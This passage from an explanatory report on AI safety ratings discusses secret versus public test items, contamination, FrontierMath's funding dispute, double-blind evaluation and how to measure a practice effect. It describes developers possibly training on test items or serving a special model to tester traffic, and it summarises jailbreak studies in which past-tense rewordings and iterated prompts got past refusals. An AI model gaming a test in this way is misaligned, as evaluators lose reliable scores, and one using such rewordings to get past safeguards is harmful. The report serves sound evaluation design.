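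NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three tests, which cover quantum devices (641 trials), human genetic variants (10,000 trials) and emergencies visible in images (3,000 trials). NIST publishes a plan for each test and intends to add harder tasks as models improve, but its road map has no schedule for retiring individual items. An earlier NIST programme, ARIA, was much more open, with plans to give participants all the evaluation data so that they could study how risks arise. Sharing all the data suits research better than it suits repeated ranking.

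Blind testing at NIST is voluntary, so companies that do not take part go unrated. It also tests a submitted model, whereas Plumbline aims to assess the app that families use.

| | What developers can see | What stays hidden | When items change | Protection during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Practice prompts and grading rules | 12,000 official prompts and the grader | When data show that a prompt has worn out | Agreements with providers |
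| ARC Prize | Public tasks | Semi-private and private tasks | New series about once a year | No-retention agreements, or no internet access |
| NIST | Test plans | The test data | Harder tasks as models improve | Models go to NIST |

### Questions on a developer's servers

Truong and colleagues think AI tests need stricter secrecy than school exams because a company that hosts a chatbot can store every test question, while a student remembers only a few. Plumbline's 400 questions reach Orrin's computers the first time anyone asks them.

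MLCommons arranges "whitelisted" channels, through which providers agree to accept its test prompts without treating them as abuse. But this requires the provider's consent and lets the provider identify the test traffic, so the provider could store the prompts or serve a special version of the model on that channel.

A newer technique hides the test questions from the developer altogether. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a trial at Google. The evaluator's prompts and Google's model went into an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that keeps data private even while processing it. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with unreleased MLCommons prompts,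 and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts. Neither evaluator could see the model's internals, and Google could not see the prompts or the replies. A 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic and UK AISI had used only public material.

The trial improves on a developer's promise not to look at the test, but the enclave ran on Google's own cloud service and the test needed Google's cooperation. A developer that cannot see the replies cannot check the grading, so the evaluator would have to show the developer some failures before publishing.

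None of this helps Plumbline with an unannounced test, because asking Orrin for a no-retention agreement would reveal who is testing. If Tilly has a setting that keeps chats out of training, Plumbline can use it and trust Orrin to honour it. Plumbline's best protection is that Orrin does not know which of its customers' questions belong to a test. That protection largely ends when the results are published, because Orrin can then search its records for a burst of overdose questions on the published test dates. Plumbline should therefore assume that Orrin can find all 400 items once the first table appears, and write new items for the next table.

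### FrontierMath

The dispute over FrontierMath arose because OpenAI had paid for the test and could read most of it. Epoch AI, a research institute, released FrontierMath in November 2024 as a collection of unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The best models then solved less than 2 per cent of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 per cent.

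Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the work only when OpenAI announced its score, in an update to Epoch's paper. Its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from saying so earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. In January 2025, Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see most of them with their solutions. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on them. Epoch was still preparing the held-out set needed for an independent check at the time of the announcement.

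Epoch admitted it should have negotiated harder to be open with its contributors. It published who owned the problems and who could see them, and set aside 50 problems for which OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch later added a harder tier and did not give OpenAI the solutions to 20 of its problems. Withholding only the solutions is a partial safeguard, since a rich company can hire mathematicians to work them out.

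Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10 per cent. The lower score does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had announced, OpenAI may have let its version compute for longer, and the two tests used different selections of problems. But a held-out set and an early disclosure would have made the December score much easier to believe.

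### Familiar and fresh questions compared

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested whether familiarity with a public test raises models' scores. The researchers had people write roughly 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, similar in difficulty to those in GSM8k, a popular public arithmetic test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8k tended to drop further, which suggests that they had partly memorised it.

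Later studies found similar signs in programming. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Moghaddam gave models a description of a software bug without the code and asked which file contained it. The best accuracy was 76 per cent on a well-known public test and 53 per cent on projects outside it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that test in February 2026, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes and that many of the questions they failed were faulty. Although public access had spoiled the test, it had also let people find the faulty questions.

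*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), from the data company Scale AI, has a public set of tasks and a private set built from companies' own code. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 23.1 per cent of the public tasks and 14.9 per cent of the private ones, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7 and 17.8 per cent. Both models may have scored lower on the private set because company code is harder to repair, rather than because they were already familiar with the public tasks.

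Evidence about safety tests is less direct. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about how people used to do these things. GPT-4o complied with 1 per cent of the original requests, but for 88 per cent of them it complied with at least one of up to 20 rewordings. Ghosh and colleagues report a small study by the company PRISM Eval, in which the success rate of harmful prompts rose from 8 to 78 per cent after fewer than five rounds of improvement. Both studies show that a refusal can depend heavily on wording. But both searched for wording that worked, which ordinary customers do not do, and neither shows that a developer had trained on the original prompts.

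MLCommons has two large sets of safety prompts from the same pool, so it could supply the missing measurement just by publishing each model's score on both.

### Calculating the effect of practice

Even without practice, a system may score higher on either the practice items or the test items because that set is easier. Testers can see how much of the gap comes from difficulty by giving both sets to a second system that has never seen the practice items.

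Suppose Tilly answers 97 per cent of the practice items safely and 91 per cent of the held-out items, a gap of 6 points. Another chatbot, whose developer never received the practice items, scores 90 and 88 per cent, a gap of 2 points. The practice items seem to be about 2 points easier, which leaves 4 points for Tilly's familiarity with them:

(97 − 91) − (90 − 88) = 6 − 2 = 4

Tilly's rating is already based on the held-out items, so Plumbline should leave it at 91 per cent rather than subtract those 4 points. The 4 points are a reason to be cautious about any score that Orrin advertises from the practice set.

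With only 40 practice items, the estimate is very rough. If Plumbline asks every question ten times and the answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of the 4 points is about 3.6. The 95 per cent confidence interval then runs from about minus 3 to plus 11, so there may be no effect at all. With 400 practice items it would run from about 0.7 to 7.3. With 12,000 items in each set, each asked once, the margin would be about one point either way. (Both chatbots answer the same questions, so the true margins may be somewhat narrower.)

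The comparison also assumes that the practice items are easier than the held-out items by the same amount for both chatbots. Several chatbots not exposed to the practice items make a better comparison than one, and an earlier version of Tilly may be better still. Plumbline could ask Tilly all 440 questions before releasing the 40 practice items, but that would put the held-out items on Orrin's servers sooner. If Plumbline publishes the practice items, it may have no unexposed chatbot left to test next year.

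A positive result doesn't prove that Orrin cheated, because it may have honestly repaired the faults it found without the repairs reaching other questions. A result of zero doesn't rule out cheating, since Tilly may do equally well on both sets if the held-out items have leaked or if Orrin has tuned Tilly to Plumbline's style, which both sets share. The random split that makes AILuminate's two sets comparable also makes them poor at detecting this kind of tuning. To look for it, Plumbline needs a third set on the same subject from different writers, ideally based on how real customers ask questions.

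### The case for open items and the case for secrecy

When all items are public, another group can repeat the test and check whether the result holds. It can also argue that a question is unfair, or notice that the test leaves out an important danger. Other groups can't do this with a secret test, and a rater that sells advice to developers could quietly choose questions that favor its clients. Truong and colleagues also worry that a growing number of closed tests will produce conflicting rankings that outsiders cannot reconcile.

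Government institutes mostly prefer to keep test items secret. In 2026, ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including Britain, the United States and the European Union, agreed on *Best Practice*. *Best Practice* states that evaluators can reduce the risk of contamination by keeping questions or answers private. It also advises evaluators who borrow a test to inspect its items by hand where possible, which they cannot do if its owner keeps them secret.

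In the same guidance, the network warns that evaluators can overfit to a test, even without a developer's involvement, if they adjust prompts and settings while watching the final score. It recommends separate items for a first look, for tuning and for the reported result, with perhaps 20 to 30 per cent reserved for the reported result. The guidance is mainly for tests of ability and excludes refusal testing, but Plumbline's pharmacists could apply the same approach by refining their grading rules only on the practice items.

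Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators publish the purpose of a test, how they scored it, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends withholding a large proportion of the test questions, because developers can use released questions to generate new training data, but it doesn't specify the exact amount. Evaluators should also withhold anything that could help someone build a weapon or bypass a safeguard. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Canadian paper as a case for maximum transparency, which is accurate for its recommendations on methods but not for those on test questions.

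This seems the right division for a safety rating. Keeping only the answers secret, as Epoch did with some problems, would achieve little, because Orrin can easily train Tilly to respond cautiously to a question it has seen. But keeping the items secret makes it more important to be open about everything else, so Plumbline should publish the number of questions on each subject, the grading rules, how often its pharmacists disagreed and who paid for the work.

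### Retired items and outside inspectors

A rater can keep its test questions secret while they are in use and publish them later. Plumbline could publish all 400 questions, with the replies and grades, when it replaces them the following year. Readers could then check last year's rating in full, and developers would get a large new practice set. If Plumbline wants to track progress over time, it could retire a random half each year and keep the rest for comparison, though reusing questions would increase the risk of leaks. It should not release only the questions that every chatbot now passes, because they would make the test look easier than it was. Questions that would help someone cause harm should stay private even after retirement.

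Readers also need to know that the published questions are the ones Plumbline used. On the day of the rating, Plumbline can publish a cryptographic hash of the question file, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character. When the file is released a year later, anyone can compute its hash and check that it matches the published one.

Orrin may not want to wait a year to challenge a low score. In the meantime, a neutral body could read the hidden set, recheck a random sample of the grades and report how many faults it found. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada considers impartial third parties, including the government institutes in the network, well suited to keeping hidden sets and running the tests. Those institutes work closely with developers on other projects, so they too would have to disclose their ties.

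Plumbline could start more modestly, such as with two pharmacology lecturers who have no ties to any of the six companies. Orrin could send them its objections, for instance that Plumbline's questions use brand names Tilly's customers would not recognise. The lecturers could then check the hidden questions without showing them to Orrin. If they found 12 faulty questions out of 400, Plumbline would drop them from every chatbot's score and recalculate the table.
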